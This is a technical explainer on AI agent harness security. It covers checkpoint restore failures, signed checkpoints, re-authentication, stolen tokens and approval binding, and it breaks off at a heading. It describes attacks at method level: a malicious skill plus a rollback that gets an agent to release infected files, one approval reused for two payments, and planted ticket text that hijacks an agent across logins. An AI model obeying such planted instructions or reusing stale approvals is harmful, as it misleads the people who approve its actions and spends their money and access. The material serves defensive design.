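Wu and colleagues define a general requirement called execution continuity. The security-relevant information a session carries across a restore, including its decisions, assumptions and past actions, must be a combination that one valid, uninterrupted run could have produced. A restore can break this requirement by creating a combination that no such run could have produced, such as a passed test alongside a file that nobody tested. It can also create a plausible state from which the agent does something an uninterrupted run would not permit, such as paying twice on one approval.

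They identify five ways this happens. One is incomplete internal state coverage, where the checkpoint leaves out something the session needs. Suppose an agent checks a settings file and notes that it is valid, then a crash wipes the file. The harness restores the note but rebuilds the file from an old template, and the agent deploys settings it never checked.

Inconsistent checkpoint state occurs when the harness has saved every part of the session but restores the parts from different moments. For example, it may restore the conversation from after a successful test but the code from before the fix, so the agent submits the vulnerable code as if it had passed the test.

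External state mismatch means the world has changed since the checkpoint. An agent might restore a list of employees allowed to receive confidential documents, then send the next document to someone who has since left the company.

In unbound nondeterministic replay, a resumed agent repeats a step and gets a different result. If a release depends on a random selection of tests, the second selection may miss a defect that the first revealed. An attacker who can force restores can keep restoring the session until the agent makes the decision the attacker wants.

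The last kind is unrecorded external effects, where a rollback leaves the agent with no record of something it did. Suppose an agent creates a cloud credential and crashes before saving its identifier. After the restore, it creates another. The original still works, but the agent has no record of it and won't revoke it.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated three attacks in test environments. In Hermes, a malicious skill (a set of installed instructions for a task) guided the agent through removing malware from a project and checking the result. The release then failed, and the user followed the skill's advice to roll back. This restored the infected files but left the successful check in the agent's conversation, so the agent released them. In Cline, a forwarding rule meant for a test mailbox ended up on a real one, because the mail service had switched mailboxes and restoring the agent's task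 history did not switch it back. In LangGraph, one approval led to two payments, much as in Action Replay.

The attackers did not alter a checkpoint in any of these cases. In the first two, a person had to choose to roll back, which would have looked like a sensible response to an error.

### How often restores go wrong

Wu and colleagues measured how common these failures are by running 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, 1,735 runs in all. They restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for the five failures. The table gives the share of each system's 347 runs in which they confirmed each failure.

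| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint state | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% |
| External state mismatch | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% |
| Different result on replay | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% |
| Unrecorded external effect | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |

E2B's snapshots saved files, memory and running programs together, which eliminated the two failures of internal state but not the others. Hermes and Cline save files that LangGraph and CrewAI leave out, but the restored files and conversation can come from different moments.

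Wu and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a security ranking, because the systems save checkpoints at different times. They say CrewAI had zero external mismatches because it saved its checkpoint before the agent depended on anything external. E2B has no automatic checkpoint schedule, so they took a snapshot after every tool call.

The percentages also overstate the danger in one respect, because the researchers counted a piece of state as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. That includes many ordinary reliability faults. They turned 30 of the confirmed failures into working attacks, but assumed that the victim had already installed a malicious skill. The percentages understate the danger from unrecorded external effects, which were rare mainly because most of the benchmark tasks involved local files, databases or simulated settings.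 An agent that pays invoices or sends messages all day has far more chances to repeat an action that wasn't recorded.

Some failures are easy to fix. The researchers found 1,357 places where saved state depended on a phrase such as "now" or "current state", whose meaning changes after a restore. A harness can save the actual time, file version or account name instead.

Saving the checkpoint before an action instead of after it mostly replaces repeated actions with skipped ones. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and the save. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first, typically because the agent repeated it, and in 93 when the save came first, typically because the agent skipped an action it had never carried out. These are not rates for ordinary crashes,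 because the test always caused the failure at the worst possible moment.

### Building a signed checkpoint

A signature alone would not have stopped any of these attacks, because the checkpoints were genuine. Signing protects against someone who can write to the storage.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. If anyone changes the data, the fingerprint no longer matches. But an attacker who edits a checkpoint can also replace its fingerprint with a new one. A digital signature prevents this because only the holder of a private key can produce it, while anyone with the matching public key can check it.

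Signing the state alone would still let an attacker use a genuine checkpoint in the wrong place or at the wrong time. The signature should therefore cover a small record with further details. If H is the hash function and n is the number of the checkpoint, the record is:

recordₙ = (H(stateₙ), session identifier, principal, policy version, H(recordₙ₋₁), n)

The principal is the person or program the agent works for. The harness has the whole record signed and saves the signature with the checkpoint. It verifies the signature and checks every field before it resumes the session.

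| Field | What an attacker could do without it | What the harness compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the state | Edit the conversation, files or approvals | A new hash of the loaded state |
| Session identifier | Substitute a checkpoint from another session | The session the user asked to resume |
| Principal | Resume one person's session for somebody else | The identity of whoever is resuming it |
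| Policy version | Bring back rules the company has replaced | The policy now in force |
| Hash of the previous record | Remove or reorder records in the history | The record before it |
| Counter | Present an old checkpoint as the latest | A count kept outside the checkpoint |

The principal field is only as reliable as the harness's identity check when the session is resumed. If the policy version does not match, the session can still continue, because the harness can load the conversation and apply the current rules.

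Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so if somebody removes record 12, the hash in record 13 won't match record 11. But a chain that ends at record 12 is still valid, so an attacker could delete every later record and present 12 as the newest. The counter reveals this deletion, provided that the attacker can't turn it back. If the harness keeps the latest number in a file beside the checkpoints, an attacker can restore an old copy of that file too, and if the number is inside a virtual machine, restoring a snapshot of the machine resets it. The count belongs in a separate service, or in a security chip whose counter can only increase.

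The private key needs similar separation. An agent that runs under the developer's account can reach a key in her home directory. A separate signing service or a security chip can use the key without revealing it, but an intruder who controls the harness can still request signatures. If an agent reads a planted instruction before the harness saves the session, the checkpoint will contain that instruction and still have a valid signature, because the signature proves only where the checkpoint came from.

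If the signature covers a single record with the hashes of both the files and the conversation, the harness can refuse to combine files from one moment with a conversation from another. That rule would have stopped the Hermes attack, which depended on old files and a newer conversation. It would also rule out Cline's option to restore one without the other, unless the harness discarded any test results that no longer applied.

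Users still need a way to return to an earlier checkpoint on purpose. If the latest checkpoint is number 17 and the user wants to return to 12, the harness can create checkpoint 18 with the state from 12 and a note of who asked for the rollback. The counter keeps rising, and an investigator can see what happened. However, the employee in Authority Resurrection could use this same procedure, and every signature would be valid.

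### One approval and two payments

Suppose the company with the web shop has another agent that pays its bills. A courier sends an invoice for €1,200, and the finance manager approves one payment. The harness numbers the approval 301 and saves it as unused in checkpoint 17. The agent then pays the courier. Before the harness can save checkpoint 18, the courier's receipt service returns an error and the agent crashes.

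The harness restarts from checkpoint 17. The signature is valid, the state matches its hash, the session and principal are correct, the policy has not changed, and the record fits the one before it. The separate counter also stands at 17, which confirms that this is the latest checkpoint. But approval 301 still appears unused in the restored state, so the agent pays the courier again under a new reference.

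Adding more fields to the checkpoint wouldn't help, because it was accurate when the harness signed it and the payment came afterwards. Only a record outside the checkpoint can show that somebody has used the approval.

The company could keep that record in an approval service. Before the harness contacts the bank, it must claim approval 301 from the service, which marks the approval as used and issues a payment reference. After the crash, the agent tries to claim 301 again. The service rejects the claim and returns the original reference. The harness checks that reference with the bank, finds that the payment went through, and continues with the receipt.

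If the crash comes after the claim but before the request reaches the bank, the approval is marked as used although the bank hasn't paid. The harness shouldn't release the approval just because no confirmation arrived, since the bank may have paid and the reply may have been lost. It should first ask the bank whether the payment went through, or leave the decision to a person.

The record also has to connect each approval to the action it permitted. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The school approves the purchase, and the agent authorises payment to one supplier, then returns to an earlier checkpoint to compare another. If the agent relies only on the restored workspace, it might ask for the approval again or go ahead with the second supplier. The paper proves that even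 a complete list of calls, actions and authorisations is not enough without the links among them, because two identical lists can require opposite decisions. In the courier's case, a log might contain an approval for €1,200 and a payment of €1,200. Without approval number 301 on both, the harness can't tell whether a new request repeats that payment or belongs to another invoice for the same amount.

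Two copies of a session might also try to use the same approval at once. Khan had several processes resume one saved LangGraph session that was waiting for approval. LangGraph refused a later attempt to reuse the approval, but when the processes ran together, each could carry out the approved action. In 36 of 40 test configurations, the action happened as many times as there were processes, and in the other four it happened nearly that many times. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared store before doing anything else. With this repair, only one process went ahead in each of ten repetitions.

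Khan found another fault in all five LangGraph releases he tested. When he answered the same saved approval question first with yes and then with no, LangGraph stored the no but acted on the yes again. A manager who goes back to a checkpoint to refuse a payment could therefore see it approved.

Finally, it must be impossible to roll back the outside record along with the session. Zheng and colleagues note in *ACRFence* that a user of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores credentials, reported that a single-use token reappeared after a restore from a snapshot. If the approval service keeps its list of used approvals in a database and an administrator restores last night's backup, every approval used today becomes available again. The service needs a log that survives such a restore, or it should cancel all approvals issued before the restore.

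### Keeping withdrawn permissions withdrawn

A record of used approvals doesn't by itself deal with permissions the company has revoked. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents an experimental runtime, the software layer that starts agents and controls what they can do. This runtime checks saved permissions against current ones.

When someone starts a new copy of a session from a checkpoint, Agent libOS keeps a permission from the checkpoint only if the original session still has it and the current task's limits allow it. It also removes permissions that have expired or that allow only a fixed number of uses, and discards pending actions.

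Suppose the bug-fixing agent's checkpoint includes permission to read the shop's repository, permission to change it, and one approval to publish a release. After the checkpoint was saved, the company revoked the permission to change the code. The resumed session can only read the repository. To publish a release, it needs a new approval, even if nobody used the old one. This will sometimes annoy users, but if the old approval carried over, each copy of the session could use the same single-use approval.

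Zhang tested Agent libOS with 33 scripted tasks. With the complete system, none of the 119 actions that took place were unauthorised. When Zhang switched off the mechanism that reduces permissions for copied sessions, one of 120 actions was unauthorised. The mechanism can therefore stop a violation, but one case is too few to estimate how often it would be needed. Because the scripts chose the actions, the test also does not show how a model would behave after a restore.

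Agent libOS handles the uncertain payment in the same cautious way. It records an action before contacting the outside service. If a crash leaves the outcome unclear, it marks the action as unknown and does not repeat it automatically. If the service cannot confirm what happened, the task may have to wait for a person. The system passed all six of its main crash tests, which required that a restart never send the same request twice.

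Agent libOS trusts whoever administers its database, and the hash on its list of task limits has no secret key, so someone who can edit the database could change the limits and calculate a new hash. Signatures address this weakness. Zhang does not claim that the records are tamper-proof. A company that expects attacks on its storage would need to sign the permission records as well as the checkpoints, and keep the list of revocations where an attacker can't replace it with an older copy.

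### Which products sign their checkpoints?

Published tests do not identify a product that uses the full design, with a signature over all these fields and a counter kept elsewhere. In the tests closest to this question, Khan examined five frameworks, and only Microsoft's AutoGen AgentChat rejected altered state with a clear error. He does not attribute the error to a signature, and a simple check of the data's format could also produce one. LangGraph accepted and saved some data that broke the format its own program had declared.

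Wu and colleagues don't mention signatures when they describe how LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B save and restore sessions. They study what happens after a session is faithfully restored, so the omission is weak evidence that these products don't sign their checkpoints.

A company can test its own tool on a session that contains nothing important. It can change a harmless word in the saved conversation, leave the format intact and try to resume. If the session opens without a warning, the tool isn't checking a signature on that part of the state. The company can then replace the newest checkpoint with an unaltered older one. If the tool rejects the edited copy but accepts the old one, it detects tampering but not rollback.

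## When should an agent session have to prove its identity again?

A signed checkpoint identifies a session's owner, but the harness still has to check that the owner is the one asking to resume it. A session needs fresh proof of identity when someone resumes it, when instructions start arriving from a new device, when the agent needs more permissions, and when the user's permissions change. At other times, the software can renew its own credentials without interrupting the user. Fresh proof works well against a thief who has copied a token, but it does little to stop malicious text planted where the agent will read it.

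### The person, the client and the process

Re-authentication can check the identity of the person, the client or the process. The person is the user whose authority the agent uses. The client is the program that sends the agent instructions, such as a terminal, a web page or a phone app. The process is the running copy of the harness, on a laptop or on a rented machine in a data centre.

A passkey can check that the user is present. The service sends a random number, and the user's device signs it with a stored private key after she touches a fingerprint reader or enters a PIN. A client can also sign a random number with its own key, which shows that the order comes from a program or device the user has enrolled. For a process in a data centre, the platform that started it can confirm which program it launched and issue the process a short-lived certificate. This kind of proof is weak on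 a laptop, because malware running under the developer's account can often start the same program or read the same files.

Passing one test is little evidence that a session would pass the others. If a colleague sits down at an unlocked laptop, the client and the process are genuine but the person isn't. The hostile page that connected to OpenClaw's gateway was the wrong client, but the gateway accepted it because it presented the right token.

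A new token doesn't necessarily mean that the person has proved their identity again. After a login, a service usually issues a short-lived access token, which the harness sends with each request, and a refresh token, which the harness exchanges for another access token when the first one expires. The exchange doesn't involve a person, so an agent can hold a one-minute-old token that comes from a three-week-old login. OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for logging in to one service with an account at another, lets an application require a login no older than a set number of seconds. To get fresh proof of the person's identity, a harness has to request something like this.

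### Resuming a session, step by step

Suppose the developer fixing the delivery dates stops on Friday with the work half done. On Monday morning the company moves her to another team, so she can still read the shop's repository but can no longer change it. At ten o'clock the harness receives a request to resume her session.

To identify the requester, the harness first has to send them to the company's identity provider, the service that manages employees' accounts and logins, and require a new login with a passkey. It then compares the account with the principal in the checkpoint. If they differ, it should refuse the request, even if the requester is an administrator. An administrator who needs to continue the work can start a new session under their own name.

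Next, the harness checks whether the request comes from the original device. When the session began, the laptop created a pair of keys in its security chip, and the harness recorded the public one. The harness now sends a random challenge, which the laptop signs together with the session's identifier so that nobody can use the answer to resume a different session. If the developer is using a new phone, it won't have the matching key, so the harness can have her confirm the request on the laptop or enrol the phone as a new device. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Key Binding* (2026), a draft from May, would link this step to the login by including the client's public key in the identity provider's signed statement of who logged in. Another program couldn't then use a copy of the statement without the private key.

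If the session resumes in a data centre, the platform also has to certify the new process. The certificate it issued to Friday's process should not carry over.

The harness then requests a new token for each service, since the checkpoint should list the permissions the session had but contain no working tokens. It also cancels Friday's refresh tokens, so that any copies made over the weekend can't produce new access tokens. Under the current MCP rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client must name the server each token is for, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. If the ticket tracker leaks its token, the thief can't use it at the repository.

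When the harness asks for access to the shop's repository, the identity provider issues a read token but refuses a write token. The harness should tell the developer and, as Agent libOS does, discard pending actions before the agent continues with what remains. It should not look for another credential that still works.

That last mistake is easy to make with MCP, because its authorisation rules cover only servers reached over HTTP. A server that the harness starts on the developer's machine normally takes its credentials from the environment. If the environment still holds a shared team key, the agent could keep changing the shop's code through a local server after the identity provider has refused. The company has to either include these old keys in re-authentication or remove them.

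### One stolen token

On Tuesday at 10:00, malware on the developer's laptop copies her files, sends them to a thief and deletes itself. The files include the harness's access token for the ticket tracker, issued at 9:40 and valid for one hour, and its refresh token. She was also signed in to the tracker in her browser, so the thief has her session cookie too. The tracker's protections for these credentials determine what the thief can do with them from another computer.

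| Stolen credential | What else the thief needs | How long the copy is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer access token | Nothing | Until 10:40 |
| Bearer refresh token that changes with each use | Nothing | Until the tracker notices that two parties have used it |
| Token protected by DPoP | The harness's private key | Not at all without the key |
| Certificate-bound token | The private key for the certificate | Not at all without the key |
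| Device-bound browser cookie | Nothing at first, then the device's private key | Until the cookie expires, typically within minutes |

Requests made with a stolen access token look legitimate to the server, so Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens to limit the damage. But the thief here also has the refresh token. The MCP rules require the service that issues tokens to rotate refresh tokens for programs that can't keep a secret, which includes most software on a user's machine. Each time such a program uses a refresh token, it gets a new one and the old one stops working.

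Rotation can reveal a theft, but not immediately. Suppose the thief uses the refresh token at 10:05. The harness still has a valid access token, so it doesn't try to refresh until 10:40. When it presents the old refresh token, the tracker can detect that two parties have held it and cancel the whole series. The thief's latest access token may keep working for up to another hour. If the developer had closed her laptop for the weekend at 10:01, the thief could have kept refreshing until Monday.

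A copied token is useless by itself if it is sender-constrained. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published two ways to build such tokens. The first is RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The harness creates a key pair before it asks for a token, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the harness sends a signed statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The tracker checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature, so the tracker refuses the request.

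Like the key that signs checkpoints, the DPoP key should be kept in a security chip, or a thief may copy it along with the token. Replay is another weakness, because the signed statement doesn't cover the body of the request. An MCP client sends all its tool calls to the same address by the same method, so a thief who finds a statement and the token in a log could use them for a different tool call until the statement expires. To prevent this, the server can accept each statement only for a short time and reject any whose unique number it has already seen.

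*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes the second method. The client proves that it holds a private key while setting up the encrypted connection, and the tracker checks that the token contains the fingerprint of the matching certificate. The thief's connection fails that check, and there is no separate signed statement to capture. But many companies end the encrypted connection at a load balancer, which then has to pass the certificate details to the application in a way nobody can forge. The method suits programs in data centres, whose operators already manage certificates, better than it suits laptops and browsers.

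Browser cookies need a different solution, and Google's is Device Bound Session Credentials. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* explains that Chrome creates a key pair for the session and protects it with the computer's security chip. The site issues a short-lived cookie and asks for proof that Chrome still has the key before issuing another. Someone who steals the cookie can use it for the few minutes it has left but can't renew it.

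*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced the feature in April for Chrome 146 on Windows, with macOS to follow, although Rubery's post gives version 145. It has been on by default for Google Workspace users on Windows since 28 May, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Other sites have to add support themselves. DBSC can protect a web page from which someone directs an agent, and the accounts in a browser that an agent operates, but not the tokens a harness keeps in its own files.

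The thief in this example left the laptop at 10:00. If the malware had stayed, it could have used the key without copying it. With DPoP, it could also have collected signed statements dated in the future for the thief to use after the malware was gone, unless the tracker required each statement to include a recent random value chosen by the tracker. Sender-constrained tokens force a thief to keep working through the victim's machine, which makes the theft harder to sustain and gives monitoring software a chance to detect it.

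### When rights change during a session

A one-hour token can be a problem even if nobody steals it, because it can stay valid after the developer loses access. If the agent gets its token at 15:25 and a manager withdraws the developer's access at 15:30, the agent can keep using the token until 16:25. A service could check every request with the identity provider, but this would slow each request down, and a fault at the identity provider would stop all the company's agents.

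Continuous access evaluation avoids most of those questions because the identity provider tells the services when something changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard messages for this. The profile became final on 29 August 2025, according to CyberDefenders' *Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP)*. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* reports that the OpenID Foundation approved two related standards with it, one for delivering the messages and one for reporting changes to an account's security.

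In the example, the manager changes the developer's team at 15:30. The identity provider notifies the services subscribed to its events, in a signed message, that the details in her tokens have changed. The repository service verifies the signature, finds her sessions, and stops accepting changes from them. When her agent next tries to submit a change, the service rejects it and the harness has to request a new token, which now allows only reading. The delay is now the time it takes for the message to arrive and the service to act on it, regardless of the token's lifetime.

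CAEP has messages for other changes too, such as a revoked session, a new or deleted credential, a laptop that no longer meets the company's security rules, and a higher estimate of risk. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale intend the profile to cover "human or robotic users", so a message could also be about an agent with its own account.

The system works only if every relevant service listens for these messages. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an MCP deployment can involve many parties across different organisations. If the repository service receives the message but a deployment tool doesn't, the agent keeps its access to the deployment tool until that token expires. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes how to handle revoked sessions and changed credentials, but a product can comply without supporting every use case in the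 profile. A company should therefore ask each supplier which messages its product acts on. The MCP authorisation rules don't list CAEP among their standards, so an MCP server that follows those rules may not listen for any CAEP messages.

Nor does a message that ends the login stop a job that the agent has already started on another machine under a separate account.

### A genuine user with a hijacked agent

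At 14:00 on Wednesday, the developer's agent reads a ticket with planted instructions. At 14:30 its access to the repository expires, and the harness prompts her to log in again. She started the session and renews it with her own passkey on her laptop, so all the checks correctly pass. The hijacked agent receives a new token, and the attacker keeps access that would otherwise have ended at 14:30.

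Sender-constrained tokens don't help here, because the agent's requests come from the right harness with the right key. A certificate for the process doesn't help either, because the platform launched that program.

Requests for extra authority can go wrong in the same way. In step-up authorisation under the MCP rules, when a token doesn't cover an action, the server should list the missing scopes, and a client acting for a user should try to get a token that includes them. If the planted text leads the agent to try to change a repository that it could only read, the developer may see a genuine consent page. The page might show the permission requested, but the server wouldn't normally have any information about the ticket that caused the request.

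Under the rules, the client should also request its earlier scopes along with the new one so that it doesn't lose them. This saves the user some prompts, but the agent's authority tends to grow during the session, so someone who hijacks the session later gains more authority. A harness can return to the smallest useful set of scopes whenever the session resumes.

A login page that showed the developer the exact change, and allowed only that change, would give her a chance to notice the attack. She would then be approving the change as well as proving her identity.

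Separating the credentials from the model offers better protection. Bu (2026) suggested this in June on an IETF mailing list, in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*. The component that uses the credentials can have its own, narrower policy and so still enforce limits after injected text has changed the agent's plan. In the developer's case, such a component could hold the repository token and block any attempt by the model to send data to another repository.

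Continuous access evaluation could also help a little. If monitoring software detects the agent contacting an unfamiliar server, it can report a higher risk, and the identity provider can warn other services. The warning depends on someone noticing the hijacking first, and an agent that misuses only familiar services may never trigger it.

### Agents without a person, and people with too many prompts

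If a harness asked for a passkey every 15 minutes, a developer would have to respond about 30 times in an eight-hour day for one agent, and about 150 times for five. She would probably stop reading the prompts within a few hours.

An agent that constantly asks for logins trains its user to accept the requests, and makes a false request harder to spot among the real ones. Attackers have exploited this habit outside AI. In September 2022, an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one.

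The published rules for agents contain little evidence on how many prompts are too many. Model Context Protocol warns that badly chosen scopes "may require frequent user interaction" and tells servers to ask for all the scopes an operation needs in a single request, but it gives no figures. A sensible approach is to reserve prompts for events that change the risk, such as a resumed session, a new device or a request for more authority, and to let software handle routine renewals.

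Repeated identity checks are essential for an agent that runs when nobody is there to respond. Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a library in several repositories between 18:00 and 06:00. The easy solution is to give it a key that lasts for months. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap of November 2026 acknowledges that existing servers rely on "pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens".

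She could instead log in at 18:00 and grant the agent permission to propose changes to the named repositories until 06:00. The platform gives the agent's process proof of its identity, which the process uses to get a new ten-minute token whenever the old one expires. It renews the token about 72 times overnight without waking her. A copied token works for at most ten minutes, and if the company suspends her account at 22:00, the agent loses its access by 22:10. If the agent needs something outside the grant, it leaves a question for the morning and continues with the other repositories.

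The tokens should name both the developer and the agent, so that they show whose rights apply and that the agent was involved in the work. OAuth token exchange, another IETF standard, can record both. It also lets an agent trade its token for a narrower one before it hands work to a subagent, so a subagent that only runs tests doesn't have to receive permission to propose changes.

These arrangements shorten the time a stolen token is useful, but an agent that has read planted text at 19:00 will still pass every renewal until morning. For unattended work, the company has to rely on having given the agent narrow permissions at the start.

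### The standards in late 2026

Under the MCP rules of July 2026, clients must now check which authorisation server answered them before redeeming a login code, and they can't reuse one authorisation server's credentials at another (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These requirements protect the login from a malicious server that tries to collect codes meant for an honest one. The rules still have clients send an ordinary bearer token with every request, and they don't list DPoP among their standards. Authorisation also remains optional.

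In an August post, the maintainers acknowledged that this leaves a gap, because the protocol's authorisation assumes that a person approves access in a browser, while more and more requests come from agents acting for someone who isn't present (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They plan to finalise the project's DPoP specification and choose a standard way for agents to identify themselves, and are discussing how a client could show that a person is present. But the working group on agent identity was still forming in mid-November, and the maintainers had moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. The roadmap does not guarantee that the release will include this work.

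Companies can already use Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the protocol. The company's existing identity system handles access, so employees don't have to connect an agent to each service by hand, and administrators control which MCP servers people can use, according to Model Context Protocol. This reduces prompts and gives the company one place to refuse a new token. The extension depends on ID-JAG, a method in which the identity provider issues a signed statement that the client exchanges for a token at the other service. ID-JAG is unfinished. In August it was an IETF draft in its fourth revision that vendors were already shipping, according to the glossary of Zuplo, a company that sells software for managing connections between programs.

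Much of what agents need already exists in OAuth. The charter text of the IETF group responsible for it lists token revocation, token exchange, step-up authentication and DPoP as parts of the framework. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) likewise applies existing standards to agents, treating each agent as a workload, meaning a running program with its own identity. Its authors work for companies that include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, a large identity provider, so the approach has a good chance of adoption.

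The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, took up the proposal, and by 9 September a group document had replaced the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The original draft was informational and set no binding requirements. The group is also writing a format for credentials that tie a workload's identity to a key. According to minutes from the IETF's July meeting, the credentials draft was in its last round of group comments, and its authors hoped to finish before the November meeting in San Francisco. The OAuth group was at an earlier stage with agents. Its July session at the IETF (2026) included talks on what agents need that current standards don't provide.

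NIST has so far only asked for input on agent identity. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes it as a request for views on how organisations should identify and control agents, and an outline of a possible project. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced his 10 November talk on the next steps. A company that needs rules for its agents now will have to assemble them from finished OAuth and OpenID standards and check that each of its tools supports them.

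## How can standing approvals be limited so that a hijacker cannot use them?

A hijacked agent can pass every identity check because its user is genuine and has just logged in. The user's earlier approvals partly determine what the hijacker can do next. With a standing approval, the agent can take any covered action without prompting the user, even one the hijacker chose. A company can make approvals much less useful to a hijacker by limiting each one to an exact operation and a short period, and by checking those limits when the action takes effect.

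### The usual settings

Coding agents generally offer some version of these four settings, under various names.

| Setting | What the user decides | What a hijacker can do without a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Each action | Nothing that needs approval |
| Allow for the session | One kind of action, until the session ends | Repeat that kind of action during the session |
| Allow by rule | Everything that matches a saved rule | Anything that matches, in later sessions too |
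| Run without asking | Nothing | Anything the agent's permissions allow |

OpenClaw's "Allow Always" creates a rule, while the "bypass permissions" flag that Cline switched on by default made the agent run without asking.

Administrators can also set rules for other people's agents. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes settings called Always Allow and Always Deny. GitLab doesn't show the agent tools that the user's role may not use. A project's rule overrides the rule for the group of projects it belongs to, but it can't be less strict. GitLab allows any tool that has no rule.

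These settings determine when the harness asks for approval, but not exactly what an approval covers. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compares how several products handle this. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ties each decision to one tool call and a fingerprint of its arguments. According to its documentation, Claude Code checks a second time where a file path leads when the agent opens the file. Codex's documentation does not state what a one-time approval covers. LangChain and OpenHands, two widely used frameworks, run an approved call without rechecking that the approval is still valid.

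### What has to match

Approval binding requires the harness, or the service that carries out the action, to compare the request with the approval at the moment of execution. If an approval A is valid from time s until time e, a request R at time t may go ahead only if:

action(R) = action(A), arguments(R) = arguments(A), target(R) = target(A), principal(R) = principal(A), and s ≤ t < e

Suppose the finance manager gives the bill-paying agent approval to send €1,200 to the courier's bank account before 15:00. The approval does not cover a larger amount (different arguments), another bank account (a different target), a request from another agent (a different principal), or a payment at 15:00 or later. A hijacker who tries any of these needs a new decision from the manager.

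The comparison must use the final request, after every step at which an attacker could have influenced it. Kumar (2026) includes this requirement in *Loopjacking* and adds that a person may approve an open-ended task only if the product makes clear how broad the approval is. Tests and security advisories have shown released products applying an approval to a different operation from the one the user reviewed. In Kumar's tests, showing the user the complete operation and comparing it again at the time of use blocked the attacks and still let unchanged operations through.

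Course slides from UT Austin show that the basic check needs little code. The program stores a hash of the proposed action with the approver's name, an expiry time 15 minutes away and a random number. Just before acting, it recomputes the hash, checks the time and marks the number as used.

The program in the slides also checks facts that aren't in the request. In an example about a student's quiz, the person approved the action when the quiz was unpublished, nobody had attempted it and there was one recipient. If any of these facts has changed, the program must ask for approval again, even if the request is identical.

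### Expiry, single use and refusal by default

A short expiry time protects against a hijacker who arrives after the approval has expired. If a manager's approval lasts 15 minutes and the agent reads a planted instruction after 20, the hijacker can't use the approval. But a hijacker who is already in the session can use it before it expires.

An approval that works only once prevents repeats such as the courier's second payment, provided that every program checks the same record of used approvals and a rollback can't reset that record. The IETF draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (July 2026), which is not an agreed standard, acknowledges that checking a receipt offline can't rule out that another program has already used the approval. Under the draft, the approver signs with a key that the approval system's operator doesn't have, so someone who takes over that system can't forge a decision.

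By default, the harness should refuse an action if no rule or approval matches it, or if the harness can't complete the check, for instance because the approval service is down. GitLab does only the second. It follows what it calls the fail-closed principle when its governance service has a persistent error, but it allows a tool that has no rule.

### Checking when the change takes effect

An agent may read an approval at 10:00 and submit the change at 10:06. If a manager withdraws the approval at 10:05, a check at 10:00 will miss the withdrawal. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service checks the approval at the last point where it can still block the change.

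The service needs evidence that a live approval exists for this exact change, that the facts the approval relied on are still true, and that any earlier step the change depends on is complete. It also needs evidence that the request matches the approved change in its target, operation and contents, and that nobody has cancelled the branch of work the request came from.

A program called CommitGate examines this evidence in a fixed order:

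1. It confirms that every required piece of evidence is present exactly once.
2. It verifies that the right service signed each piece, and that all the pieces belong to the same justification.
3. It looks up the current state of the approval, the facts, the earlier steps and the branch of work.
4. It compares the request with the approved change.
5. It passes the request to the service that makes the change, which checks the authority again in the same indivisible operation as the change itself.

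The fifth step closes the gap between checking and acting. If the manager withdraws the approval after step 4, the service still refuses.

In step 2, CommitGate requires the pieces of evidence to belong together, because each can be current even when the change is not authorised. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then changes to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live, and version 8 is still current. A program that checked these two facts separately would allow the change, although no live approval covers version 8.

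A process can continue after one justification fails if there is another justification for it. For example, if two managers approved the same payment and one withdraws approval, the other manager's approval is enough.

The last check is harder when one company service holds the approvals and another makes the change, because the two can't easily act as one indivisible operation. In that case, the approval service issues a short-lived reservation that works once, for one exact change. A manager who withdraws the approval can't recall a reservation already issued, so the withdrawal may not take effect until the reservation expires.

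### How well the commit-time check worked

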